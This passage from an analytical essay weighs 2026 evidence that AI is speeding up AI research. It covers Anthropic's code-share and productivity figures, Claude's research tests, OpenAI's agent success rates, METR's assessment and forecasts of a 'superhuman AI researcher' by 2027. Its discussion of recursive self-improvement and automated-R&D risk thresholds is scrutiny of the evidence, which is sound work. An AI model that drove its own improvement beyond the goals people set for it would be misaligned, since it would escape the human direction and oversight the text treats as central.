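Counting output is not much better. Cherny's 259 pull requests in thirty days come to fewer than nine a day, and in late January he reported 22 on one day and 27 on another. These figures don't show that his output nearly tripled within a month, because he chose which days to mention and an agent can easily split the same work into smaller pull requests.

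A better measure would be how long it takes to produce each new version of comparable difficulty. These intervals will keep getting shorter if the gain compounds, but level off after an initial drop if it happened only once. Seeing the difference takes at least four or five versions, and Cowork, as a new product, had been through only one.

Anthropic could get an answer sooner by randomly giving half of the Claude Code team the latest version of the tool and the other half the three-month-old version, with the same model in both, and comparing how quickly they finish similar tasks. Repeating this every three months would show whether each version still speeds up work on the next. Giving both halves the same tool but different models would separately measure what better models contribute. METR's difficulties with its trial suggest that some developers would refuse to give up the newer version,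 but an employer can insist more easily than an outside researcher.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how AI researchers spend their time, along with the share of research spending that goes to capital such as computers instead of staff. After a single gain, people move to the work that AI hasn't sped up and stay there. In February, Cherny said Anthropic was still hiring developers because someone has to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next. If gains were compounding through the whole process, this list would get shorter each year.

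Any such measurement also has to account for the chips and staff that AI companies keep adding, which speed up research whether or not the agents help. If a company doubles its computing power and finishes its next model in two thirds of the time, the agents may have contributed a lot or nothing.

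## What Anthropic and OpenAI measured when AI worked on AI

When Simon Smith and Alberto Romero argued in January that AI had begun to improve itself, almost their only evidence was the share of code that AI wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI published much more evidence during 2026, and from August to October Anthropic let METR study its internal data. These figures suggest that the January claim was premature. In January AI was mainly speeding up the writing of software, but by the autumn it was probably speeding up the work of making better models.

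### Anthropic's count of code

Anthropic reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's official codebase. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the merged lines that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

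Anthropic thinks 80% is too low, because its tracing has gaps and the other 20% includes code that ordinary programs generate automatically. A second figure supports this. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024, before Claude Code existed. If people had typed a fifth of those lines, they would have been writing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024. That is hard to believe, given that one employee reported writing no code for about five months.

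Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in output per engineer, but it compares today's output with 2024 in one place and with 2021 to 2025 elsewhere in the same article. Output was flat until the end of 2024 and then rose during 2025, so the two baselines can't give the same multiple. The 2024 baseline fits Anthropic's description of its chart better.

The company warns that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity. Critics add that models use more lines than a person would for the same function, with longer comments and extra tests. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. When code takes almost no effort to produce, people also ask for code that is barely useful.

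Amdahl's law strengthens the objection. If coding was half of an engineer's work in 2024, faster coding alone could at most double the number of finished features, so an eightfold rise in merged code means engineers now merge much more code per decision. Some of the extra code is useful. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would never have spent four years of someone's time on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of work.

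A simple economic model gives a rough estimate of the real gain. If code and other work matter equally and can partly replace each other, output is proportional to √(code × other work). Eight times the code, with no change in other work, gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. If half of the code is padding, the useful code is only four times as much, and output doubles (√4 = 2).

The count also covers everything Anthropic builds, including products such as Cowork, tools such as Claude Code and the software that trains models, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain went into the next Claude. It also doesn't show that gains compound. Code per engineer was about 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. If gains compounded steadily, it would rise by the same factor each quarter, but it more than doubled and then grew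 by about 40%. Three quarters are too few to tell whether the growth is slowing.

In March, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its Claude Mythos Preview model compared with no AI. The median answer was four times as much, though the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that people are poor at judging this kind of speedup.

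### Claude as a researcher

Anthropic's research tests have more to do with whether a model can help produce a better one. In one, Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without changing the result. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic cautions that real training runs won't speed up nearly this much, since the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program is. The test shows that each Claude is better than the last at one job involved in making its successor, but it doesn't measure whether the successor arrived sooner.

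Anthropic also tested models' judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude Code had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

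The judge preferred the suggestions of the model that people were calling AGI over the holidays 51% of the time. That is a poor result, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Two other findings suggest that it was too early in January to talk of a loop. A Claude model judged that by May 2026 Claude Code succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems. That was 50 percentage points higher than six months before, so the rate around the release of Opus 4.5 was about 26%. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and became as good only in the first half of 2026.

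The most impressive case came in April, when Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

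Anthropic concluded in June that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, because Claude was still far behind people at choosing goals. It thought gains could still compound with people setting the direction and Claude doing the rest. Code review had already become a bottleneck there, because Claude wrote code faster than people could review it.

### OpenAI's success rates

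OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) covers the company's use of agents in its own research. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

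These tasks were requests that people in OpenAI's research organisation gave to agents in the course of their work, not tasks written as a test. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), described the method in September. An AI classifier judged from the sessions whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many of the vaguer tasks that are hardest for agents. OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison.

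Real requests are better evidence than an artificial benchmark, but the success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate, and their choices change. From August to October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If researchers gave the agents equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52%. If they learned to send four monitoring jobs for every coding job, it would rise to 68% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers may just as well have begun delegating harder work, in which case the figures understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI itself cautions that the rise doesn't measure a change in ability alone.

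The gap between 79% and 25% is surprising for systems known mainly for writing code. A likely explanation is that watching a training run has a narrow goal, while code that serves a model to millions of users has to be fast, reliable and compatible with a large existing system. Dogan's prototype at Google did not include most of that work.

The 46% is also low next to METR's results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes about half of METR's week-long tasks, but agents at OpenAI failed or needed help on most two-to-four-hour jobs. A researcher's request often lacks the full instructions and clear checks that METR's tasks have. Intervention also matters a good deal, since in OpenAI's September data a person stepped in at least once in over half of the *successful* four-to-eight-hour tasks.

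These figures concern work on models, so they are more relevant to self-improvement than anything people knew about Cowork. However, they measure how much of the work agents can do, not how much sooner the next model arrives. By August, OpenAI's staff were also running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but the company had much more computing power, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

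Spending on agents has grown even faster. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at list prices, though part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. A hypothetical question in the November report gives a better idea of the benefit than spending does. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is crude because a team would presumably let its least productive members go first, but it is far below the multiples that Anthropic's staff report. In Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

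### How fast one lab is improving its models

To find out whether gains feed back into better models, METR tried to measure how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

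Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

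METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed more than AI did to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. So progress at Anthropic may well have been speeding up when Smith and Romero wrote about a loop in January, but mostly for other reasons.

The AI Futures Project turned METR's findings into a forecast five days later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. This is close to what one gets by taking 80% of the measured acceleration:

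1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Their own model had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance, even under the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed.

They now forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, and they tried several methods. The term roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

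| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend what staff say about how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speedup that comes with each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
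| Keep only the runs of their full model that reach a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026 | February 2027 |

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. Now all the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because an error in that data would affect several dates at once.

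### Whether the gain compounds

A doubled pace doesn't prove that gains compound, since it could also come from a single large boost. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, gives a reason to think otherwise in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through both better methods and more computing power. If each had supplied half of the old pace and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times the research labour, because √9 = 3. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that doubling the overall pace would take four to nine times the research labour when the acceleration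 begins.

AI's contribution then has to keep growing to sustain the doubled pace. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work, and Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to make up for that. On this argument, a pace that stays doubled for months is a sign that AI's contribution is increasing. Cotra guesses that the gain in labour is now about tenfold, close to the roughly twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff informally report.

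Under the same model, large gains in staff productivity can have modest effects on progress. The fourfold gain that staff reported in March would double the pace of discovery (√4 = 2) and make AI models improve only 1.5 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2). Lifland and colleagues consider a lower figure, 1.2 times, for May. If that and the November estimate are both right, AI's contribution more than tripled in six months, from an extra 20% to an extra 70%. Compounding could produce that increase, but so could Anthropic having two much better models in that period for other reasons.

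### Grounds for doubt

METR's measured speedup could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer, either because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. He still considers the central finding significant.

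Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions include METR's reasons for the 80% figure. The forecast of a 1.7-fold speedup depends directly on that percentage, and at 40% the same arithmetic would give less than 1.4.

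In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, LessWrong writer invertedpassion (2026) points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and would benefit from appearing to accelerate. He still thinks a crude form of recursive improvement is already under way. Anthropic also has an incentive in the other direction, because its safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold for concern. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

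METR's result did not surprise Zvi Mowshowitz, who in January had thought the dangerous kind of self-improvement still lay ahead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

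Rob Wiblin had urged caution about such evidence earlier in the year, in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* The episode probably dates from before October 2026, since its description calls October 2025 "last October". Wiblin accepts that there were many signs of acceleration, including models that could complete a full day's programming and Anthropic's revenue growing at an annualised rate of 8,400%, but he gives four reasons why AGI could still be a long way off.

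The steep revenue trend is less decisive than it looks. Growth of 8,400% a year multiplies revenue by 85 in one year and by more than 7,000 in two, which no company can sustain for long. Revenue also measures demand for Anthropic's products, which could grow quickly even if Claude contributed nothing to its successor. METR's assessment is harder to dismiss because it measures the improvement of the models themselves. But it covers only one year at one company, and forecasters are using it to predict a kind of research that no AI has yet done without people choosing the goals.
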